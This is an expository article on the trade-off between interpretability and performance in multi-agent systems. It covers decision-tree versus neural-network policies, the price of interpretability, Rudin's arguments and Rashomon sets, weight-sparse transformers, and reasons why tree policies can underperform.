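# Interpretability and performance in multi-agent systems: the trade-off and why interpretable models can do worse than black boxes

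## Background on agents, policies and explanations

Interpretability, in artificial intelligence, is the degree to which a person can understand how a system arrives at its outputs. Researchers in explainable AI try to improve this understanding by building systems simple enough to read or by producing explanations of systems that are too complex to read. Much of this work concerns one model answering one question. A multi-agent system is harder to understand because several artificial agents, sometimes alongside people, act in the same environment over time, and each one's actions change the situation for the others. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) list air traffic control, train scheduling, cyber defence and autonomous driving among the possible uses of such systems.

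The agents that do best at such tasks mostly use neural networks, which have thousands to millions of numerical parameters that a person cannot follow. Simpler agents are easier to interpret, but requiring them can reduce a team's performance.

### Markov games

An agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action. The rule that turns the information into the action is its policy. To describe several learning agents at once, researchers commonly use the Markov game, a model with $N$ agents that runs in discrete time steps. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, set it out as follows. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, a full description of the situation. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$, which carries part of the information in $s$, and its policy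 $\pi_i$ picks an action $a_i$ from those open to that agent. The actions of all $N$ agents together determine the next state, usually with some element of chance, and each agent receives a number $r_i$, its reward. One run of the game from start to finish is an episode. An agent's return is the total reward that it collects over the episode:

$$R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_i^t$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lowe and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95, so a reward ten steps ahead weighs about 0.60 as much as an immediate one. Return is the usual measure of how good an agent is, as accuracy is for an image classifier.

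The research repeatedly uses a small task called *Simple Spread*, from PettingZoo, a software library of test environments. Three agents move about a plane with three landmarks and have to cover all the landmarks without bumping into one another. At each step an agent can move left, right, up or down, or do nothing, and an episode lasts 25 steps by default. The agents share a reward based on how far each landmark is from its closest agent, and each agent involved in a collision loses one point.

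An agent in this task receives 18 numbers: its own velocity and position, the relative positions of the landmarks and its teammates, and values reserved for messages. The full state has 54 numbers. For instance, the agent observes where its teammates are but not how fast they are moving. This is called partial observability, meaning that each agent observes only part of the state.

When an agent observes only part of its environment, it can sometimes use earlier observations to work out what the current one leaves out. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, therefore defines a policy for cooperative teams as a rule that maps an agent's whole history of observations and actions to its next action. Many designers use memoryless policies, which depend only on the latest observation. Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies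 with memory, though they do well where little is hidden. There are also far fewer of them. An agent with two possible observations and two possible actions has only four memoryless policies, while Amato's formula for policies with memory gives $2^{2^5}$, or about 4.3 billion, over five steps. Adding a second agent of the same kind squares the number of possible team solutions, because each solution combines one policy per agent.

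### Training together, acting apart

When agents learn together, all their policies keep changing, so the same move in the same state can lead to different results early and late in training because the other agents now act differently. Lowe and colleagues dealt with this by giving each agent a critic, a second network used only in training. The critic estimates the agent's future return, $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, from information about the whole situation and the actions of all the agents. Given this information, the next state no longer depends on how the policies have changed. Each agent's policy still uses only its own observation $o_i$, and the agents are deployed without their critics.

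This arrangement is called centralized training with decentralized execution, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant approach to cooperative learning. In one of Lowe and colleagues' experiments, a "speaker" agent could see which of three coloured landmarks was the target but could only send signals, while a "listener" agent could move but did not know the target. The listener reached the target in 84.0% of trials with critics that drew on both agents, compared with 32.0% with DDPG, the single-agent learning method that Lowe and colleagues had extended.

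A designer could instead let one central controller choose every action using all the observations. As Amato points out, such a controller can outperform separate agents, but it needs fast and reliable communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with five actions each have 125 joint actions, and ten such agents have nearly ten million. Most cooperative systems therefore use separate policies. An explanation of what one agent did has to start from what that agent observed, even though its policy was trained with information the agent doesn't have in use.

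### Two kinds of agent

Reinforcement learning produces the agents described so far. The learning program lets each agent act, records the rewards, and adjusts the agent's policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, which people also can't work out by inspecting the policy if it is a neural network.

An LLM agent instead makes its decisions with a large language model, a very large neural network trained on text. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, say such systems plan, use tools and maintain memory over many steps. The vocabulary of Markov games fits them loosely. The observation is the text the model has received so far, an action may be a message to another agent or a call to a search engine, and success at the task usually takes the place of the return. Designers steer an LLM agent largely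 through written instructions, and its messages are often in ordinary language. This makes it look more readable than a policy network, but the computation that produces its words is far larger. Raza and colleagues also argue that the risks of such a system depend on the whole sequence of its steps, so an explanation of the final output covers only part of what matters.

### A policy as a tree and as a network

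A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which compares one input with a cutoff, and at the end of every path stands an output. When the output is an action, the tree is a policy. Milani and colleagues trained trees for the landmark task, among them one of depth two, meaning at most two tests per decision, that takes an agent to one of the landmarks. A simplified tree of that depth, made up for illustration, could look like this:

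- Is the landmark to the right of the agent?
  - If yes, is it also above the agent? If yes, move up; if no, move right.
  - If no, is it above the agent? If yes, move left; if no, move down.

Suppose the landmark is three units to the right and two units up, and each move covers one unit. The agent moves up twice, then right three times, to reach it. Anyone can trace the agent's path by hand from any starting point. Doing so also shows that the agent can't stop at its landmark. All four of the tree's endpoints are directions, so after arriving, the agent moves down, left, up and right around a small square for the rest of the episode. A deeper tree could include an endpoint for standing still.

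Lowe and colleagues used neural networks with two layers of 64 units as policies. For an agent with 18 inputs and 5 actions, such a network has $18 \times 64 + 64 \times 64 + 64 \times 5 = 5{,}568$ weights and 133 bias terms. This is tiny by current standards, and a person with a calculator could work through one decision in a few days to find which of the five outputs is largest. But no step in the arithmetic corresponds to "the landmark is on the right", and the person would have to repeat the whole calculation for the next observation. Such a model is therefore a black box even to someone who has every weight.

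A policy's interpretability depends on its size as well as its form. Milani and colleagues limited their decision trees to a depth of six, which allows up to 63 tests and 64 endpoints. Each decision takes at most six tests, but few people could keep a whole tree of that size in mind.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A designer can make an agent's decisions understandable in two broad ways. The first is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches an output. The small tree is an example, and people can read the same model that chooses the agent's actions. The second is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training.

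*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes two widely used post-hoc methods. LIME explains a single decision by fitting a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour on similar inputs. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide an output among the inputs that contributed to it. LIME's explanations are local, meaning they concern one decision, while a global explanation describes the whole model.

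Explaining a model's decisions afterwards leaves the model unchanged, and Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that this approach requires no sacrifice of predictive performance. But the explanation is separate from the model and can disagree with it. Fidelity measures how closely the two match. Lipton gives the example of a game-playing agent with a second model that puts its strategy into words. The developers trained the second model to reproduce explanations from human players, so its sentences could sound right without describing how the agent chose its moves.

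The same decision tree can serve as an explanation or as a policy. Milani and colleagues trained neural networks and then fitted trees to imitate them. If the network still makes the decisions and the tree only describes it, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and should be judged by its fidelity to the network. But Milani and colleagues wanted the trees to make the decisions. In that role, a tree's return matters more than its fidelity, so a tree that departs from the network and collects more reward is the better policy.

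### Three senses of "interpretable"

Lipton's paper is best known for its argument that "interpretable" covers several different properties. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

*Simulatability* requires that a person can step through every calculation of the whole model in reasonable time, given the input and the model's parameters. The tree of depth two easily meets this standard. Lipton does not think all trees do, since a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes the total size of a model from the work needed for one output. For example, a full tree of depth six contains 63 tests, but any one path uses only six.

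*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, as the test "is the landmark to the right?" does. A tree whose inputs were anonymous mixtures of sensor readings would not be decomposable, however small it was. Lipton adds that apparent meaning can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age or weak immunity.

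*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

Later work uses the same three terms but defines them differently. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranges them as levels, so that any model a person can simulate also counts as decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The tree with anonymous inputs is a counterexample. Milani and colleagues say small trees have all three properties, but they take algorithmic transparency to mean that the tree can be verified. Their claim would be doubtful under Lipton's definition, because their trees are derived from neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which lacks the guarantee his definition requires. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026)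 gives another version, in which the path from input to output must be open to scrutiny, and still describes interpretability as ill-defined.

The relation between "interpretable" and "explainable" is also unsettled. Garouani and colleagues observe that some studies use the two words interchangeably, and cite one account that makes interpretability a component of explainability. In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues treat interpretability as a relation between a system and a particular observer, and explainability as the communication of reasons. On their view, a policy can be interpretable to an engineer but opaque to a passenger. A claim that an agent is "interpretable" therefore means little unless its author says in which sense and, ideally, to whom.

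### What needs explaining, and to whom

Explaining a single agent usually means explaining why it took a particular action, such as turning left. A multi-agent system also raises three other questions.

One problem is credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. When the three agents in the landmark task receive a shared reward for covering the landmarks, the reward doesn't show whether all three contributed or two did the work while the third wandered about.

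Messages between agents also need explaining. In Lowe and colleagues' experiment, the listener moves towards a colour in response to a signal, so its action makes sense only to someone who knows what the signal stands for. The agents developed this code themselves during training. Under several older learning methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and moved to the middle of the landmarks, which shows that a message may have no effect.

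Joint behaviour may not be visible in any single agent's policy. Suppose each of the three agents has the small tree from above, but with a different landmark. The team now spreads out because the landmarks differ, although no tree contains an instruction to spread out. Woodgate and colleagues mention a harmful case from traffic research. If every driver in a queue learns of an additional road and switches to it to save time, the delay for everyone can grow. The rule "take the quicker route" is easy to read, but a person could read it in every car without foreseeing the jam.

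Which of these explanations matters depends on who is asking. For example, in a rail network where an agent controls each train, one train might stand at a junction for ten minutes. The developer needs to know whether the system is working as intended and, if not, which agent's policy is at fault, so credit and joint behaviour matter most. The operator in the control room must decide quickly whether to override the agent, so a short explanation of this one action is more useful than a complete one. A passenger who missed a connection may ask whether the system treated the train fairly and what would have led to a different outcome. These people correspond to three of the four audiences that Woodgate and colleagues list. The fourth is regulators, who want to know whether the system makes its decisions safely.

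The usual argument for giving explanations is that they build trust. Lipton is sceptical of this as it stands, because if trust were simply confidence that a model performs well, a good record would be enough and nobody would need to look inside the model. He suggests that willingness to hand over control should also depend on which cases the model gets wrong. Supervision adds little if the model fails only on cases that people would also get wrong, but someone should keep watch if it fails on cases that people find easy.

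An operator's trust in agents should match their reliability, which varies with the situation. Suppose the train agents do well on ordinary days and badly in snow. An operator who always distrusts them will override good decisions, and one who always trusts them will let bad ones pass. A useful explanation helps the operator tell the two conditions apart, for example by showing that a policy ignores longer braking distances. An explanation that raises confidence equally in all weather does harm in snow, even if it is satisfying to read. Experiments with people are needed to find out which effect an explanation has.

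## What the trade-off is, and whether it exists in general

A trade-off between interpretability and performance can mean that the best interpretable policy for a task performs worse than the best policy of any kind. It can also mean that a particular interpretable policy performed worse than a particular neural network in an experiment. Either claim can be true without the other, so anyone arguing about the trade-off needs to specify which one they mean.

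### The price of interpretability

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies that a designer could use for a task, and let $\Pi_I$ be the subset that the designer counts as interpretable, such as all decision trees of depth six or less. Write $J(\pi)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ collects on average over many episodes. The best attainable returns are

$$J^* = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi), \qquad J^*_I = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_I} J(\pi)$$

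The performance lost by requiring interpretability is $J^* - J^*_I$. This loss can't be negative, because every policy in $\Pi_I$ also belongs to $\Pi$. If the best tree scores 94, the best policy of any kind scores at least 94. The loss is zero when some interpretable policy does as well as the best policy in $\Pi$.

This guarantee fails if the interpretable policies are not a subset of the policies they are compared with. Suppose a researcher compares trees that receive the last five observations with networks that receive only the latest one. The best tree may then beat the best network, but the result would show the value of memory. A fair comparison would give the networks the same five observations.

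The performance lost to interpretability also depends on how strict a limit the designer sets. In the landmark task, a tree of depth two can't include standing still as well as moving in all four directions, but a tree of depth three can. Raising the maximum depth keeps every tree that was already allowed, so it can only reduce the loss or leave it unchanged.

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, use the term for this whole curve of performance against interpretability. They build each model in small steps, such as adding one test to a tree or changing one coefficient in a linear formula. Their simplest measure of complexity is the number of steps needed to build the model from an empty one. For each permitted number of steps, they look for the model with the lowest error.

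Their toy example predicts a child's age from height and weight. The best model uses both inputs and has a mean squared error of 0.25, while a model with no inputs has an error of 2.04. Their figures imply that the best model with one input uses height and has an error of about 0.42. The price of interpretability is therefore about 1.79 if the model can use no inputs, 0.17 if it can use one, and zero if it can use two.

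Counting steps is only one way to measure interpretability. The best two-input model has a negative coefficient for weight, although heavier children tend to be older. Reading this coefficient first gives an intermediate model with an error of 4.74, which is worse than using no model, while reading the height coefficient first gives an error of 1.13. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore also consider measures that favor models with accurate intermediate steps. A different measure can select different models, so the measured trade-off can differ on the same data.

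### The measured gap

In most experiments, nobody knows $J^*$ or $J^*_I$. Researchers train a network and an interpretable policy and compare their returns, $\hat{J}$ and $\hat{J}_I$. The measured gap is $\hat{J} - \hat{J}_I$. Each trained policy may fall short of the best in its own set, so $\hat{J} = J^* - e$ and $\hat{J}_I = J^*_I - e_I$, where $e$ and $e_I$ are the two shortfalls. Subtracting gives

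$$\hat{J} - \hat{J}_I = (J^* - J^*_I) + e_I - e$$

The measured gap is thus the price, plus the interpretable learner's shortfall, minus the network's shortfall. An invented example shows how they can combine:

| | Best possible return | Return after training | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any policy (trained network) | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| Interpretable policies (trained tree) | 94 | 90 | 4 |

Requiring a tree lowers the best achievable return by 6 points, but the measured gap is $6 + 4 - 12 = -2$. The tree scores two points higher because the network trained poorly. If longer training raised the network's return to 97, the gap would become 7, which is more than the 6 points lost by requiring a tree, even though nothing about trees had changed.

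A strong interpretable model can show that the performance loss from requiring interpretability is small, if researchers know an upper limit on performance. For example, if the rules of a task cap the return at 100, a decision tree that collects 90 shows that the loss is at most 10. A weak tree is less informative because a better one may exist. To show that the loss is large, a researcher has to rule out every other tree in the permitted set.

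This is feasible for some small prediction problems. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes CORELS, an algorithm that produces a short list of if-then rules. It minimises the share of training examples the list misclassifies plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point. CORELS uses mathematical results to discard most possible lists without checking them, and it found a provably optimal list for a set of Florida criminal records in under a minute.

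Older methods add one condition at a time and never prove that the result is the best available. They may produce 200 conditions when five would be as accurate. Rudin points out that when such a model does badly, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the restriction to simple models or the search for one ($e_I$ in the notation above). Even CORELS proves that its list is optimal only on the training examples, and another list may do better on new cases.

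### How a constraint can lower, preserve or raise accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, apply statistical learning theory to this question for classifiers, which are models that assign a label such as "disease" or "no disease" to each input. They suppose that somebody has judged each classifier in a set $\mathcal{H}$ to be interpretable or not, without defining interpretability themselves, and call the interpretable subset $\mathcal{H}_I$. A learner then picks the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples, either from $\mathcal{H}$ or from $\mathcal{H}_I$.

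Dziugaite and colleagues split the risk, which is the probability of a mistake on a new example, into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest risk that any classifier in the set can achieve. The estimation error is the additional risk of the classifier that the learner picked. It arises because a finite sample contains chance patterns, which a flexible model can fit as if they were real. Restricting the learner to $\mathcal{H}_I$ can't lower the approximation error and may raise it, which is how interpretability can increase the risk. But the restriction can also lower the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns.

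The outcome depends on which change is larger. In a made-up example, the best classifier of any kind is wrong on 5% of new cases and the best interpretable one on 7%, so the gap between them is two percentage points throughout.

| Training examples | Estimation error, all classifiers | Estimation error, interpretable only | Total risk, all classifiers | Total risk, interpretable only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
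| Few | 6% | 2% | 11% | 9% |
| More | 2.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Very many | 0.2% | 0.1% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Requiring a model to be interpretable improves its accuracy on new cases when there are few training examples, but with very many examples it lowers accuracy by almost the full gap between the best interpretable model and the best black box. Studies that reach opposite conclusions about the trade-off can therefore both be right about their own data.

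Dziugaite and colleagues use the VC dimension to define how many examples count as "very many". The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of inputs that the classifiers in a set can label in every possible way. For a set with VC dimension $d$ and $m$ training examples, the largest difference between a classifier's training error and its true risk shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/m}$. Once $m$ is far larger than the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, both estimation errors are close to zero, and the measured gap is close to the difference in true risk between the best interpretable classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ and the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ overall. The constraint then either lowers accuracy or makes no difference.

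A smaller set of classifiers can have a larger estimation error. When the best classifier in a set makes almost no mistakes, the bound on this error can shrink in proportion to $d/m$ instead of the slower $\sqrt{d/m}$. With $m = 10{,}000$ examples and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.01 for a large set with $d = 100$ that contains a near-perfect classifier, and 0.05 for an interpretable subset with $d = 25$ that doesn't. The interpretable learner can therefore have both a larger approximation error and a larger estimation error.

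The constraint can also make a good model harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which every input is a yes-or-no fact and the correct rule has three alternatives, such as "refuse the loan if (A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)". People can easily read such a rule. But if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, any algorithm that reliably learns these rules and writes them in this form has a running time that grows impractically fast as the number of inputs increases.

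An equivalent rule can be written in a longer form, as a list of conditions that must all hold, each requiring at least one of three facts to be true. An algorithm can learn this form efficiently if it first creates a new input for every possible triple of facts. With 20 original inputs there are 64,000 triples, counting negated facts and the order within each triple. The two forms make identical predictions, so requiring the readable one does not lower the best achievable performance. Any loss appears entirely in $e_I$, because the learner may never find the readable rule.

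These sample-size results assume that the training examples are drawn independently from a fixed source. An agent's observations depend on its own earlier actions, so the results do not apply directly to policies. The decomposition of the measured gap still applies because it only adds and subtracts returns.

### Rudin's argument and the DARPA chart

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote the best-known case against a general trade-off. She calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her paper focuses on high-stakes decisions about people, in areas such as criminal justice, medicine and credit, and also objects to post-hoc explanations. She criticizes the evidence for the trade-off, gives examples of simple models that do as well as complex ones, argues that such models should be common, and claims that readable models help developers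 improve their data.

When DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced its programme on explainable AI in 2016, it published a chart that shows learning techniques becoming less explainable as their performance rises. Rudin criticises the chart because it did not come from data and its axes have no units. She also doubts that an experiment could produce it fairly, since it would be odd to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and attribute the difference to interpretability. Anyone can also create a trade-off artificially by deleting parts of a complex model until it becomes less accurate.

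This is a good reason to disregard the chart, though the trend it depicts could still be real. The argument from subsets shows, without any data, that requiring interpretability can't improve the best achievable performance. But it doesn't show that the requirement ever lowers performance by much, and the chart gives no evidence of that either.

### Simple models that match complex ones

Rudin claims that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. Ages and numbers of previous arrests are data of this kind, but the pixels of a photograph are not. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, which takes more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm produced a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to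 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, COMPAS and the rule list had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions.

The comparison is less relevant to the trade-off than it looks, because COMPAS is secret but not necessarily too complex to follow. Rudin herself says that experts designed it by hand, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. The example shows that courts do not need a secret tool to get this level of accuracy. Rudin also cites research that bears more directly on her claim, in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predict reoffending about equally well.

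In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, instead submitted an additive model, whose prediction depends on the sum of separate contributions from each input. It won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on the competition's data.

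She also argues that published comparisons exaggerate the advantage of new methods. Journals and conferences tend to reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method carefully and the competing methods badly. This inflates the shortfall of whichever model serves as the baseline. But researchers who promote interpretable methods have the same incentive, so it doesn't consistently favour black boxes.

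The restriction to meaningful features excludes many tasks. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision and that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech. She says interpretability has to mean something different for such data. She describes networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow, and add up the similarities to choose a label. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes that researchers derived them from.

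A person can follow the final comparison in such a network, but the layers that turn pixels into the features being compared are ordinary network layers and are still opaque. Counting these networks as interpretable widens the definition, which can only reduce the performance lost by requiring interpretability. Whether a trade-off exists in computer vision therefore depends partly on whether a reader accepts the wider definition.

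### Rashomon sets

Rudin's theoretical argument is that many problems have a large number of nearly equally good models, and that a simple one is likely to be among them. The statistician Leo Breiman named this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn it into a definition. The Rashomon set of a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ contains every model whose training error is close to that of the best one:

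$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

Here $\hat{L}(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest training error, and $\theta$ is the tolerance. With $\theta = 0.01$, the set contains all models whose training error is within one percentage point of the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that falls in this set.

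One of their theorems treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If there are 100,000 complex models and 1% of them are good, a sample of 526 simple models almost certainly includes a good one, because the chance that all 526 are bad is about $0.99^{526}$, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the complex models are good, the sample needs 5,156 models to be about as likely to include one.

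Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that nobody chooses simple models at random. Small trees may all share some property that keeps them out of the Rashomon set, however large it is. A further theorem drops the random sampling and assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, that similar models have similar errors, and that the Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of similar models. Under these assumptions, good simple models provably exist. But the first assumption already contains much of the conclusion, and the three concede that most of the paper's conditions are hard to check in practice.

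The paper also reports experiments on 52 public data sets. The researchers measured the best training error and the Rashomon ratio for increasingly complex model classes, such as trees of increasing depth. In all 52 cases, the error fell at first while the ratio stayed about the same or grew. Then the error levelled off and the ratio fell. The level of complexity at which this happened varied with the data. The results also suggest a rough practical test. If several different standard methods perform about equally well on a data set, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed.

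### Noise in the data

Large Rashomon sets seem common in fields such as criminal justice and medicine. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes them to randomness in the outcomes. For example, whether a person commits another crime may depend on whether they find a job, which is not in court records. Such randomness makes a model's error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new data than in training. An analyst who notices this chooses a simpler class of models. In tests on four data sets, the trees that performed best in validation became shallower as the researchers added noise.

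They also changed up to a quarter of the labels at random in 12 data sets and counted the good trees of depth four. On average, the number rose with the noise. This supports their account, but a Rashomon set of trees contains trees that perform nearly as well as the best tree, so the set can grow while all of them perform much worse than a neural network. Semenova, Chen and colleagues also say that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

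Noisy labels narrow the measured accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes, but do not remove it. If each yes-or-no label has a probability $\rho$ of being wrong, a classifier with a true error rate of $L$ has an error rate of $\rho + (1 - 2\rho)L$ on the noisy labels. The difference in error between any two classifiers is therefore multiplied by $1 - 2\rho$. With 20% of labels wrong, a gap of five percentage points becomes three. Noise also makes overfitting worse, which hurts flexible models most. Both effects favour simple models in noisy fields, but they give little reason to expect the same result where outcomes follow closely from the inputs.

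### Readable models and better data

Rudin also objects to judging models on a fixed data set. In practice, developers look at the results, correct the data and train again, and a readable model makes mistakes easier to notice. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, using repair notes, inspection reports and accounting records on cables from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger improvements, and the most accurate models the team found were simple ones with carefully constructed features.

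The project shows that readability can raise accuracy over several rounds of work, but not that the final model has to be readable. A team could use a simple model to find errors in its records and then train a neural network on the corrected data. Post-hoc explanations can also expose some errors. Rudin mentions a network for diagnosing X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some images and identified the type of machine. She thinks either an interpretable model or an explained black box would have revealed this.

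Interpretable models also take more effort to build, because they require expert knowledge to choose the features and often a difficult search for the best model. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile when a wrong decision could keep someone in prison. An organisation with less at stake, or without staff who know these methods, may reasonably expect a larger $e_I$ and choose the black box.

### A test on language models

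Most of this evidence comes from tables of data, where simple models have the best chance. Text is harder for them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make language models more readable by changing the training process. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, normally connect almost all of their units in neighbouring layers. The researchers set all but the largest weights, which are the strengths of these connections, to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

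They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close text that opened with a single one. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average value. They measured interpretability by the number of connections in the circuit. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

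The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark is present, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The researchers also worked out how a model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

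Gao and colleagues found that, with the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the models worse at predicting code. When they made the network larger and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, both measures improved. A larger sparse model could therefore be as capable as a smaller one and easier to interpret, so the trade-off at one size was not a fixed limit.

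Because of their additional size, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. With the same amount of computation, a sparse model is much weaker than an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues think their models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, and they had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, still lists both problems as unsolved.

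As a possible way to avoid the expense, the researchers trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with components that translate between the models' internal states. When they changed the unit that represents the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. They call these results preliminary.

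The sparse models are also not interpretable in the way a small decision tree is, because nobody can follow the whole model. Explaining a circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team did this for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that freezing units at their average value is an imperfect test of whether a circuit matches the model's real computation. The experiment therefore measures how much performance a language model loses when parts of it are made easier to read. The loss for a language model that a person could follow from beginning to end is still unknown.

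## Why an interpretable policy can do worse than a neural network

A decision tree can collect less reward than a neural network on the same task for four main reasons. It may be unable to express the right rule, or it may lack information about earlier observations. Its training may miss a good tree that exists. And if it learns by copying a network, small mistakes can build up over an episode. The first two reasons limit how much reward even the best permitted tree can collect, while the last two can make the trained tree worse than that best tree.

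### Rules that a tree can only approximate

An ordinary decision tree can't represent some simple rules exactly, because each of its tests uses only one input. On a plot of two inputs, each test is a horizontal or vertical line, so the tree divides the plot into rectangles. Suppose an agent observes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1, and should turn right whenever $x$ is greater than $y$. The boundary between the two actions is the diagonal of a square, which the tree can only approximate with a staircase.

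With a single test, the best tree asks whether $x$ is greater than 0.5. Its mistakes fill two triangles beside the diagonal, which together cover a quarter of the square. Each further level of tests halves this area, so the best tree of depth $d$ gives the wrong action on a share of the square equal to

$$\frac{1}{2^{d+1}}$$

This is 12.5% at depth two and 0.8% at depth six. The deeper tree uses 63 tests to approximate a rule that a person can state in one short sentence.

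If the designer adds the difference $x - y$ as a third input, a tree with one test ("is $x - y$ greater than zero?") makes no mistakes. The loss therefore depends on the inputs as much as on the tree. In the landmark task, the relative positions of the landmarks are already such differences, so one test can check whether a landmark is on the right. If the agent received its own position and the landmark's position separately, the same check would need a staircase of tests.

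The share of wrong actions is only a rough guide to the lost return. The mistakes lie close to the diagonal, where both actions may be almost equally good, so each mistake may lose little return. But an agent may spend most of its time there, as it does when it has to keep something balanced, and so may make these mistakes often.

Designers can also use oblique trees, in which each test can combine several inputs, as in "is $2x - 3y$ greater than 1?". *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports oblique trees that perform as well as the networks they came from. But oblique trees are harder to read. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) cites user studies in which people understood ordinary trees more easily. A test on the difference between two positions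 is still easy to understand, but a weighted sum of eight sensor readings usually has no obvious meaning.

### Missing memory

A memoryless tree can't respond to anything that happened before the current observation. Suppose an agent passes a sign that points left or right, moves down a corridor and reaches a junction where it can no longer see the sign. The observation at the junction is the same whichever way the sign pointed, so the tree always picks the same direction. If the sign is equally likely to point either way, the agent turns correctly half the time, however deep the tree is. A recurrent network, which carries numbers from one step to the next, can store the direction of the sign and turn correctly every time.

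Training a tree to copy the recurrent network doesn't solve this. The training data would contain identical observations from the junction, half labelled "left" and half labelled "right", and a tree must give them all the same label.

A network without memory fails at the junction too, so this problem creates a gap only when the network has memory and the tree doesn't. There is little evidence of how much the problem reduces return in practice. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) used a task from the computer game StarCraft II in which part of the map is hidden, but their trees and networks both acted on the current observation alone.

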